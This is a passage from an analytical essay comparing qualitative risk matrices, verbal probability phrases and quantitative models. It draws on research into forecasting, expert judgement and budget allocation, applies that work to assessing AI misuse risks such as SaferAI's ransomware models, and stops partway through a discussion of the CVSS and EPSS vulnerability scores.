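- Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least in the top and bottom categories ("consistent colouring"). No grid can achieve this for all categories.

Under the first requirement, a "high" cell can't share an edge with a "low" cell, since risks near that edge could be in the wrong order, as A and B are. A "high" cell also can't be in the bottom row, because that row includes probabilities close to zero, so even its most severe cell contains some tiny expected losses. The same reasoning rules out "high" cells in the column with the lowest severity. With the other two requirements added, every cell in that row and column must be "low". For a 3×3 matrix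 with three ratings, only the pattern in the table meets all three requirements.

Under this result, a harm in the lowest probability band must be rated low however severe it is, which is awkward for anyone worried about catastrophes. A cautious organisation can rate the most severe of these harms "high" instead, but then some risks in its top category will be smaller than some in its bottom category.

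### How often the ratings fail

How often a risk matrix fails depends on which risks it is used to compare. Cox writes that a typical matrix has poor resolution and may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of pairs of randomly selected hazards. Eight to Late illustrates the problem by assuming that probability and severity are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

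Under that assumption, the main fault of the matrix above is that it leaves so many ties. Two random risks get the same rating about 43% of the time. About 12% of pairs consist of one "high" and one "low" risk, the only combination that is certain to be in the right order. The remaining 44% include one "medium" risk and could be in the wrong order, as A and B are, but such reversals make up only about 1% of all pairs.

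Real risks are rarely spread so evenly. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example in which Cox applied an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, although one happens 840 times as often as the other. Because the standard grades severity per spill, it rates the small leak "medium" and the large one "high", even though the small leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week and the large one loses ten. A matrix for AI misuse could make the same mistake if it put a scam attempted a million times a year in the same "frequent" band as one attempted a thousand times.

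Adding more factors does not make a qualitative ranking reliable. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, imagines scoring biological agents from 1 to 6 on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence, where 3 and 4 count as "medium" and 5 and 6 as "high". An agent that scores 3, 3 and 6 gets two mediums and a high, so it outranks an agent that scores 4 on all three factors and gets three mediums. If the danger depends on the product of the scores, the second agent is more dangerous, at 64 against 54. If it depends on their sum, the two are equally dangerous. An assessor therefore cannot tell whether the ranking is right without knowing how the factors combine.

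Some organisations number the grades and do arithmetic on them, which makes the ranking of risks depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose one risk has likelihood grade 1 and severity grade 5, and another has grades 2 and 3. Multiplying gives 5 and 6, so the second risk ranks higher. If the same five grades are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead, the products are 16 and 8, and the first risk ranks higher.

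Cox adds that assessors often can't grade severity objectively. For example, a failure might usually harm one person but have a one in ten chance of harming a thousand. Its typical severity is 1, its average is about 101 and its worst case is 1,000. Two careful assessors could put it at opposite ends of the scale, and a single severity grade would not show why they disagreed.

### When the worst harms are the rarest

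Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" for risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) expect this pattern in many real settings because safety work has made the most serious accidents less frequent.

Cox's example uses a 2×2 matrix and assumes that probability and severity always add up to the same number. If they add up to 0.75 and both cut-offs are at 0.5, a risk with 0.375 on both scales has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated low. A risk with probability 0.15 and severity 0.60 has an expected loss of 0.09 but is rated medium, because its severity is above 0.5. Every medium risk in this example has a smaller expected loss than every low one, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum shrinks as they move apart, while the matrix gives the higher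 rating to the pairs that are further apart. If severities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75 and the assessor breaks ties by tossing a coin, the matrix puts about 28% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for tossing a coin for every pair.

A negative correlation doesn't always have this effect, which also depends on the shape of the relationship between probability and severity. For example, if a tenfold rise in severity always came with a tenfold fall in probability, all the risks would be equal, so no ranking of them could be wrong.

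Vatanpour and colleagues looked for reversals, where a matrix rates a smaller risk above a larger one, in real data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. They took frequencies from Canadian public health reports and assigned severity scores from 10 to 100,000 by judgement. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, but every infection that the matrix rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection it rated low. The researchers produced reversals only by adding invented infections from a curve fitted to the data. The matrix did have poor resolution in the real cases, as the largest risk it rated low was a thousand times the smallest. Twelve infections are too few to show how common reversals are in practice, but they show that a strong negative correlation need not cause any.

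### Spending a fixed budget

Even a perfect ranking of risks by size would be a poor guide to spending. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the size of the environmental threats it handled with the staff and money each received. Its resources did not go mainly to the risks its own staff considered largest. This was not necessarily wasteful, because a large risk that nobody can reduce at a reasonable cost should get little money, and a small one with a cheap remedy should get some.

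Even a list that ranks measures by how much harm they prevent can lead to a poor choice. Suppose an agency has a budget of 10. One measure costs 10 and prevents 12 units of harm. Two others cost 5 each and prevent 8 and 7. If the agency funds the most effective measure first, it spends its whole budget and prevents 12 units of harm, while the two cheaper measures together would have prevented 15.

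Ranking by harm averted per unit of cost solves this case, since the ratios are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.4. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, tested this kind of index in simulations against common formulas such as probability times impact. The conditions favoured the simple formulas because their components were independent and evenly distributed, and no safeguard affected the value of another. Even so, for a given cost, the simple formulas sometimes achieved only 60% of the best possible risk reduction, while the cost-based index achieved 98% to 100%, except with the smallest budgets.

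Ranking safeguards by harm averted per unit of cost can fail when the budget is small, because each safeguard must be funded in full or not at all. Suppose again that there are 10 units to spend. One measure costs 6 and averts 9 units of harm, and two others each cost 5 and avert 7. The first has the best ratio, but funding it leaves 4 units, too few for either of the others. Funding the other two averts 14 instead of 9. With a large budget, a leftover of this size hardly matters.

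The formulas that did badly in Cox's simulations were numerical and had correct inputs. A quantitative risk model that estimates only the size of each risk, as SaferAI's nine models do, has the same weakness. A qualitative assessor who asks what each safeguard costs and how much it would help could spend a safeguards budget better.

*What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) analyses a further problem, which arises when safeguards tend to fail together. Suppose there is money for two of three equally expensive safeguards. The first two rely on the same technique, which has a 50% chance of working. Each averts 20 units of harm if it works, or 10 on average. The third relies on a different technique, which independently has a 50% chance of working, and averts 18 units if it works, or 9 on average. The first two therefore rank highest on a priority list. Together they avert 20 units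 on average, but half the time they avert nothing. The first and third avert 19 on average and fail completely only a quarter of the time. Someone who cares only about expected loss should follow the list, but someone who would accept a slightly lower average to make total failure less likely should not.

No single score can represent this preference, because the third safeguard's value depends on what else the buyer has chosen. Cox recommends comparing whole portfolios, as investors do. Terrorism rankings and software vulnerability scores are among the systems Cox lists as not doing this.

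### The 60,000 lives

The best-known estimate of the losses from poor allocation comes from Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. They started from *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), in which Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 American safety and health measures. The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved, but some saved more money than they cost and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

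In 1996 Tengs and Graham took the 185 measures that had national data, asked experts how fully each was in use, and calculated what the same money could achieve if it went to the most cost-effective measures first. According to Tengs's 1997 report for the think tank NCPA, the measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. The best allocation would have saved 1,230,000 years of life, which corresponds to about 60,000 more lives a year. Whether a measure was in use had no relation to its cost-effectiveness.

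The same report compares several spending rules on a set of ten measures, with the total held at $210 million a year.

| How the money is spent | Years of life saved annually |
|---|---|
| Actual spending | 7,645 |
| Measures with the largest effect first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures affecting the most people first | 8,999 |
| Lowest cost per year of life first | 9,325 |

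The last rule performs best, which is almost guaranteed when the same estimates are used to guide the spending and to judge the result. Funding the largest effects first achieves about 90% of the best total, so ignoring cost does much less harm here than in the worst of Cox's simulations.

The 60,000 figure rests on doubtful assumptions. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and that the government had never put 79 of them into effect. Tengs said the calculation treated only 20 of all 185 measures as entirely unused. It must therefore have counted at least 59 of the 79 as partly in use, and so reallocated money that probably nobody was spending. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some firms might have adopted such controls voluntarily.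 Heinzerling, a law professor who had opposed Graham's appointment to a senior White House post, finds this implausible for controls that cost millions of dollars per life saved, and it does seem unlikely. The size of the resulting error is unknown, because Tengs and Graham did not publish their figures for how fully each measure was in use.

The calculation also leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to nature, and it discounts future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. The discounting works against controls on cancer-causing chemicals, because their benefits arrive late.

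Some measures appear more than once, with very different estimates. One analyst put the cost of controlling arsenic at glass plants at $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another put it at $51 million. When estimates vary this much, the measures that look most cost-effective tend to be those with overly optimistic estimates, so the promised gain from choosing them is probably too large.

Even a perfect version of this calculation would not show that quantitative analysis leads to better spending than qualitative assessment does. Tengs and Graham compared an ideal allocation with what Americans actually spent, which reflects laws, court rulings, public fears and the separate choices of companies and patients. No one had used a risk matrix to allocate the $21.4 billion or had the power to reallocate it.

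### The defence of matrices

Talbot (2017) accepts Cox's criticisms in *What's right with risk matrices?* but argues that most of them apply only to a matrix used on its own. In Talbot's view, a matrix helps a group discuss its risks and decide which need attention first, and it makes little difference whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. Choosing safeguards is a separate step that needs cost estimates. For instance, a leaking kitchen pipe may be a low risk but still worth fixing because a plumber is cheap.

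The mathematics partly supports using matrices for screening. Under Cox's rules, a "high" risk is always larger than a "low" one, and when risks are evenly spread, the matrix ranks few pairs in the wrong order. Screening is less safe when the worst harms are the rarest, because assessors may discard a large risk before considering the cost of fixing it. Talbot goes too far in claiming that adding the grades for likelihood and consequence gives the same priorities as multiplying them. Adding ranks a risk graded 1 and 5 above one graded 2 and 3 (6 against 5), but multiplying reverses the order (5 against 6).

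Better design removes some of the faults. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance allows numerical bands, such as a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year. Suppose every band on both scales covers a factor of ten, and the rating is the sum of the two grades. When two risks have neighbouring ratings, the lower-rated one can still be up to ten times larger, but risks two or more ratings apart are always in the right order. The lowest band also no longer reaches down to zero, so a rare catastrophe need not be rated low. Such a matrix, which is also a coarse quantitative model, could usefully sort AI harms that range from petty fraud to a pandemic, but it could not reliably show which of two safeguards is better when one averts three times as much harm as the other.

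AI developers mostly assess risk in written arguments, where they weigh evidence, name the likely attackers and explain which safeguard would stop them. Cox's results on matrices apply only to grids and scores, so they do not cover these arguments. Rozell advises against rating systems even in emergencies, and recommends either a very simple numerical model or informal expert judgement, which at least does not look more objective than it is.

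The theorems also compare each rating with the true probability and severity, which no assessor of AI risk knows. Sorting existing numerical estimates into bands only loses information, but those estimates may be bad. Risk A in the first example is 1.8 times as large as risk B. Suppose an analyst estimates both expected losses with independent errors, and about two thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. The analyst will then rank B above A about 36% of the time, even without using a matrix. For AI-assisted biological attacks, estimates this accurate would be remarkably good.

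## Experiments on numbers, decomposition and formulas

Researchers have tested whether numbers, formulas and decomposition each make estimates more accurate. Most of these experiments used political forecasts, medical and psychological predictions or general-knowledge questions rather than AI risks.

### What rounding a forecast costs

The largest body of data on numerical forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave percentages for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) measured how much accuracy forecasts lost when rounded, using 888,328 of the project's forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

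The team sorted the forecasts into two, three or seven categories to match different ways intelligence analysts write. The two-category version corresponds to phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is probably true. The three-category version corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-category version to the official American vocabulary, in which "even chance", for example, means 45% to 55%. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores. The table shows the average increase per question, and a higher score is worse.

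| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original errors were so small. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to three categories changes that forecast to 17% and the squared error to 0.028, which is about seventy times as large. The median loss from rounding superforecasters' estimates to three categories was 55%, much less than the average of 236%.

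For most forecasters, then, "low, moderate or high" discards useful information, while seven phrases with stated ranges discard almost none. This supports using a well-defined scale more than it supports using percentages. The calculation also understates the information lost by using words, because it assumes that every reader knows the midpoint of the category the writer had in mind.

The forecasters all gave percentages, so the study shows what happens when good numerical forecasts are made less precise, but not whether people think better in numbers. They also made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, while AI developers often have to judge harms that may be years away.

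The Brier score also understates how much rounding matters for rare harms. Suppose an assessor believes that a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening this year but writes "remote", which the reader takes to mean 3%. If the assessor is right, the expected Brier score rises by only (0.03 − 0.001)², or about 0.0008. But the reader overstates the expected loss by a factor of thirty and may overspend on prevention by the same factor. Verbal categories that work well for forecasting elections and border clashes can therefore be far too coarse for dividing a budget among unlikely disasters.

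### People who answer in numbers can do worse

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports an experiment that the tournament data could not provide, in which people were randomly assigned to answer in percentages or with one of seven phrases for likelihood. The participants were 208 national security officials on an advanced military course and 1,561 people recruited online. Each answered 35 questions, 30 about facts, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five about the future.

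Those who used numbers were less accurate, with Brier scores 14% worse among the officials and 11% worse among the online group. To compare the two formats, the researchers gave each phrase the average of the percentages that fell within its range on that question, and replaced each percentage with the average for its range. The finer distinctions that numbers allow therefore could not improve the scores. The result also depends on what the participants meant by their phrases. When the researchers used typical meanings from earlier research instead, the gaps shrank to 6% and 4%.

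The cause was overconfidence. The officials' numerical answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the verbal answers. Someone who is fairly sure and has to give a number may start from 100% and come down to 95%, whereas the phrase "very likely" covers everything from about 80% upwards in some official vocabularies. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the weakest participants, and the format made no significant difference among those with better than median scores.

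This finding is compatible with the rounding study because the participants differed. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers forecast repeatedly, and some of them had an hour of training. Most people in the experiment were answering an unfamiliar type of question once, with little reason to take care. Using numbers preserves the detail in a good forecaster's judgement but also allows a poor forecaster to express more confidence in a wrong answer.

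Training seems to help. In a study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025), *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance. A developer that tells its biosecurity staff to replace "unlikely" with a percentage should therefore train them first and give them practice questions with known answers. Otherwise, the change could make their assessments worse.

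### What readers take from a word

A forecast is useful only if the person who acts on it understands it. Friedman and colleagues' rounding study gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. America's military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but in their written report to President Kennedy they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

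The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to prevent such misunderstandings by publishing a table that defines its terms. "Very likely", for instance, means a probability above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of the table with almost 11,000 valid responses across 25 samples and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability that each was meant to convey. In every sample, they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

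One randomly chosen group could consult the table, while the other saw the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of the first group understood the IPCC's meaning, compared with 40% of the second. Adding the range helped, but most readers still gave a different figure from the IPCC's. Budescu suggested to the reporters that people may have mixed in their own opinions about how likely the events were.

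Another remedy is to fit the definitions to how people already use the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived ranges from the meanings Americans gave the terms, then checked the ranges against the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fell inside the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

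AI developers' phrases are harder to interpret than the IPCC's, since most come without a table defining them. If a majority of readers misjudge "very likely" even when the same sentence defines it, there is little reason to expect a regulator and a developer to mean the same thing by "meaningful uplift". However, these experiments measured how well readers understood forecasts, not how accurate the forecasts were.

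### Numbers on the axes help more than the grid

Risk matrices are meant to make risks easier to compare. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The matrices followed Britain's National Risk Register in using five likelihood categories, each about five times as likely as the one below. Participants answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two flood measures had reduced a likelihood more.

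In the first experiment, with 1,426 people, those who saw a standard matrix scored 7.6 out of 18 on average, and those who read the same information in a short paragraph scored 7.2. The difference was not statistically significant. People who saw a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75, slightly better than those who read the paragraph.

The second experiment, with 1,273 people, changed the labels. Some participants saw categories numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show the fivefold steps between categories. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. Part of this gain came from a few questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which participants could work out directly from the new labels. A large improvement remained when the researchers left those questions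 out.

The labels affected scores more than the grid did. People who read plain text with the fivefold labels and a separate key averaged 10.9, while those who saw a standard matrix numbered 1 to 5 with the same kind of key averaged 7.6. An organisation that wants staff to compare risks correctly can therefore gain more by showing the true ratios than by drawing a grid. Even with the better labels, participants got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong, although professional risk managers may do better than these members of the public.

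### Decisions made with numbers

Some officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that decision-makers will treat a guess as a measurement and act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear too. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to a foreign security force, with the risks stated in either words or percentages. They then rated their support for each action from 1 to 7.

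Numbers made people more cautious. Average support fell by 0.45 points among 1,458 people recruited online. Overall support barely changed in the first group of 208 officials. In a separate group of 199 officials, who saw only the hostage rescue, support fell from 5.3 to 4.5, and willingness to wait for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The experiment counts against the claim that percentages generally encourage recklessness, but it does not show that the more cautious decisions were better, because the invented scenarios had no correct answer.

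Organisations face a different danger when they quantify only some of what they care about. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people and found that participants favoured whichever option was better on the attribute expressed as a number.

In the clearest of these experiments, 2,000 participants chose which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer had a 95% chance of advancing in the company and a 70% chance of staying. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. The researchers varied which probabilities appeared as percentages and which as phrases, and told participants the exact percentage each phrase stood for.

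| What participants saw as a percentage | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither attribute | 32.7% |
| Both attributes | 27.9% |
| Advancement only | 44.2% |
| Retention only | 21.8% |

People who saw all numbers and people who saw all words made similar choices, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Mixing the formats changed people's choices, although everyone had the same information. In another experiment, participants hired a worker and earned money based on the worker's quiz performance. They earned 6% less when only the less informative of two test scores was shown as a number. People who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to this effect, and measured numerical ability made no difference, so hiring numerate staff may not solve the problem.

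This matters for AI because the harms analysts can quantify are not necessarily the worst ones. Suppose a company's board reads that cyberattacks enabled by its AI model will cause $140 million of damage a year, and that the risk of losing control of the model is "low but potentially severe". If boards behave like Chang and colleagues' participants, this board will favour spending on cybersecurity because that risk is given in dollars, even if loss of control deserves more money. A good risk model of cyberattacks could therefore improve the forecast of that harm while worsening how the company divides its money among all the risks.

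Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* reports that the researchers advise stressing the magnitude of whatever one can't quantify. The promotion experiment also suggests either giving every harm at least a rough numerical range or describing every harm in words for the final comparison. Requiring ranges, however, forces assessors to produce numbers where they have almost no evidence.

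### Formulas against expert judgement

The strongest experimental evidence for quantitative methods comes from psychology and medicine. For decades, researchers have given an expert and a formula the same information about a person and compared their predictions, such as how a patient will respond to treatment. They call the expert's predictions "clinical" and the formula's "mechanical".

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the results of such studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Grove and Meehl had earlier reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal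 (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula was almost always at least as good.

One reason is that formulas are consistent. A doctor who sees the same file on two different days may reach different conclusions, whereas a formula gives the same facts the same weight every time. This advantage doesn't depend on the subject, so it should apply to AI risk too.

Much of the rest of the formulas' advantage may not carry over to AI risk models. The formulas in these studies are typically fitted to data on many earlier patients whose outcomes are known, so their weights reflect what has predicted recovery or relapse. Nobody has data on hundreds of AI-assisted biological attacks to fit such weights to. In the quantitative AI risk models built so far, analysts choose the formula by reasoning about how an attack works, and most of its inputs are opinions rather than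 test results.

The studies also compare the two methods on the same information. Grove and Meehl define both as ways of combining a given set of data. An expert assessing a new AI system may know things that the risk model has no variable for, such as a change in how criminals recruit. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a risk model would compare with a well-informed specialist. It is more relevant to frequent harms such as ransomware, which produces enough incidents each year that an analyst could fit a formula to past attacks and test it on later ones.

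Formulas can also combine the opinions of several experts. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The experts give ranges as answers to questions whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. They earn more weight if the truth falls inside their ranges about as often as they claim and the ranges are narrow enough to be informative. The organiser then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the question that matters.

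Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 professional studies that had used this model to weight experts by their performance on test questions. They calculated the weights from 80% of the questions and scored the combined answers on the remaining 20%. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on a score that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. Much of the gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weighting did better on statistical accuracy alone.

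Applying the method to AI risk would take fairly little effort. Someone estimating how AI affects ransomware could first answer questions about last year's attacks. But people who answer those questions well might not be good at estimating the effects of an AI system that nobody has used yet. For engineered pandemics, it is hard even to find test questions that resemble the actual risk question.

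Intelligence agencies teach a way to structure judgments without arithmetic, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists possible explanations in a grid and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who used no set method. The analysts gave probabilities for the alternatives in a task that had a correct answer, and those who used the technique were slightly less accurate.

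Simple mathematics applied afterwards did help. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, and the average error fell by 61%. One experiment with one technique doesn't show that all structured argument fails, but a developer should not assume that a safety case's conclusion is more accurate because the case is orderly and includes a table of evidence.

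### When splitting a question helps

Decomposition has had fewer tests than formulas, and the results depend on the type of question. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong had 280 people make 1,078 estimates on ten problems, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Decomposition made estimates more accurate when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size, but often made them less accurate for more familiar quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong had already reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies and found that decomposition helped with the nine extreme and uncertain quantities but not with the other six.

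This makes sense because few people can judge numbers in the hundreds of millions, but many can judge how many customers a shop serves in a day. When someone can already estimate the total reasonably well, splitting it replaces that estimate with several that can each be wrong.

Decomposition seems likely to help with estimating annual damage from ransomware, because the figure is huge and few specialists would know it offhand. It is less clear that it would help with the probability that a single attack succeeds, since an experienced investigator may know better how often break-ins succeed than how often attackers fail at each technical step. The experiments also used problems whose answers the researchers could look up. Splitting a known quantity into parts that multiply back to it is much safer than guessing which parts determine a future harm.

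### The dispute over SaferAI's attack steps

SaferAI asks experts about each factor and attack step and then calculates the total damage. When it announced its models, a commenter named Fabien suggested instead showing cybersecurity experts a new AI system and everything it can do, and asking them directly how much damage it will cause in a year. Fabien guessed that the direct answer would be more accurate, especially when experts know much more about the system than its benchmark scores.

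Fabien mainly argued that a rigid formula omits factors that could completely change the answer. If attacks become very profitable, there may be many more of them. If losses mount, companies will strengthen their defences and governments may intervene. Defenders may also use the same AI to find and fix flaws in their software. An expert who gives one overall figure can take all this into account, at least roughly, but an expert who estimates the success rate of a single step can't.

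SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about, and that experts reach agreement on them more easily. They also pointed to a textbook on expert elicitation, *Uncertain Judgements*, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence for detailed questions. One of these is *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996). SaferAI acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to its kind of model.

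Fabien thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. Using only their answers about the steps hides that disagreement, because the organiser chooses the formula for combining them, and most of the experts might reject it.

SaferAI answered that experts may also disagree about the total because they picture different attackers or victims, and so answer different questions without noticing. Narrow questions help remove such misunderstandings, leaving only real differences of opinion. SaferAI added that a single total does not show which factor contributes most to the risk, and that its models are meant partly to show this. Experts could simply say which factors they think contribute most, but an explicit structure shows more clearly where they disagree.

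Both sides acknowledged weaknesses in their positions. SaferAI's researchers said it was unclear whether better answers to narrow questions make up for the errors from combining them. They called their models' static treatment of attackers and defenders probably the biggest drawback for now. They also had no good reply to the idea that experts who picture different scenarios might together cover more of the real uncertainty, and said they had not tested it. Fabien called the preference for direct questions a guess and admitted not knowing the field well. Fabien favoured asking experts to explain their forecasts, with explicit calculations where useful, so that others can check them.

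Predicting harm accurately and allocating safeguards don't require the same method. Fabien's objection about agreement is convincing on accuracy, because a method that produces consensus by avoiding the contested question doesn't resolve it. SaferAI has the better case on allocation, because a developer can't tell from a single figure for total damage which kind of assistance to block.

### How errors combine

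Some of this dispute is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies six factors, and about two thirds of expert estimates of each factor lie between half and double the true value. The errors multiply, so their logarithms add.

If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The product is then typically off by a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. If all six estimates are too high by a factor of 2, the product is too high by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. If that product were $180 million, the true figure would be less than $3 million.

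Real errors probably lie between these extremes. An expert who thinks that AI is overrated will tend to give low answers to every question about it. If each pair of errors has a correlation *r*, measured on the logarithmic scale, the typical error of the product is

2^√(6 + 30*r*)

because six factors form fifteen pairs and each pair counts twice. A correlation of only 0.3 raises the typical error from 5.5 to about 15. If the same expert's direct forecast of the total is typically off by a factor of 10, splitting the question helps when the errors are independent and hurts when they have that modest correlation.

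Adding detail does not automatically help either. SaferAI's ransomware model has ten factors. If each were independently off by a factor of 2, the total would typically be off by a factor of 9. To match the six-factor model, the experts would have to get each of the ten factors right to within a factor of about 1.7. These figures are rough because some factors can't be off by that much in both directions. For example, if a probability is estimated at 80%, the true value can't be twice as high.

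Asking more experts reduces some of these errors but not others. If nine experts estimate the six factors, all their errors are independent, and the analyst takes the geometric mean of their totals, the typical error falls from 5.5 to 1.8.

Now suppose the formula omits a seventh factor. Defenders have begun to use AI too, which cuts the true damage to a quarter. Apart from the experts' own errors, every total from the formula is then four times too high. Averaging the nine estimates evens out the individual errors but not the fourfold error, because no expert was asked about defenders. Adding thousands more estimates would make the average look more precise, but it would still be four times too high.

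The table compares this with much noisier direct forecasts, each typically off by a factor of 10. All the errors are invented, and the individual errors are independent.

| Method | Typical error with one expert | Typical error with nine experts |
|---|---|---|
| Six factors, nothing omitted | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Six factors, fourfold factor omitted | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Direct forecast that allows for the defenders | 10 | 2.2 |
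| Direct forecast that overlooks the defenders | 11 to 15 | 4.9 |

In the last row, a single expert's typical error is 15 if the expert ignores the defenders, and 11 if the expert allows for a twofold reduction instead of the true fourfold one. The figure of 4.9 applies when all nine experts ignore the defenders.

With one expert, the incomplete formula is slightly better than the direct forecast that allows for the defenders, because the forecast is noisy. With nine, the direct forecast is clearly better, because adding experts reduces its errors but not the formula's largest error. But if the experts overlook the defenders in their direct forecasts too, the formula is again slightly better. The disagreement between Fabien and SaferAI therefore depends heavily on whether experts who give an overall figure consider what the formula leaves out.

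Leaving a factor out of a model can also distort how money is allocated if that factor affects some kinds of attack more than others. For example, if defenders use AI mainly to repair software flaws, attacks through those flaws do less damage, while deceptive emails work as well as before. A model that omits defenders' use of AI would direct too much money to software and too little to email, no matter how many experts supplied its inputs.

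## Fields where ratings and probability models were tested on the same cases

Researchers have thousands of outcomes to study in software security, criminal justice and heart disease, so they can compare formulas with ratings or human judgement on real cases. In criminal justice and medicine, they have also studied whether using a formula led to less harm. The formulas estimate how likely an event is, but not how much damage it would do, so each is like a single factor in a quantitative risk model, except that its developers fitted it to past outcomes instead of asking experts for the value.

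### Which software flaws to fix first

Companies can't fix every known security flaw in their software. The public catalogue of these flaws, CVE, gained 25,068 entries in 2022, and a typical company fixes only about 15% of its unfixed flaws in a month.

Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10, to decide which security flaws to fix. An analyst grades how hard a flaw is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system, and how badly an attack could compromise the system's data and availability. A fixed formula turns these grades into a score, which is a rating rather than a probability. The base score, the only part that the US government publishes for most flaws, does not change when attackers are found to be using a flaw.

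The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security teams, publishes new scores daily. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's third version, a machine-learning model with 1,477 variables. These include the flaw's age, the software's maker, mentions on Twitter, whether anyone has published working attack code, and the flaw's CVSS grades.

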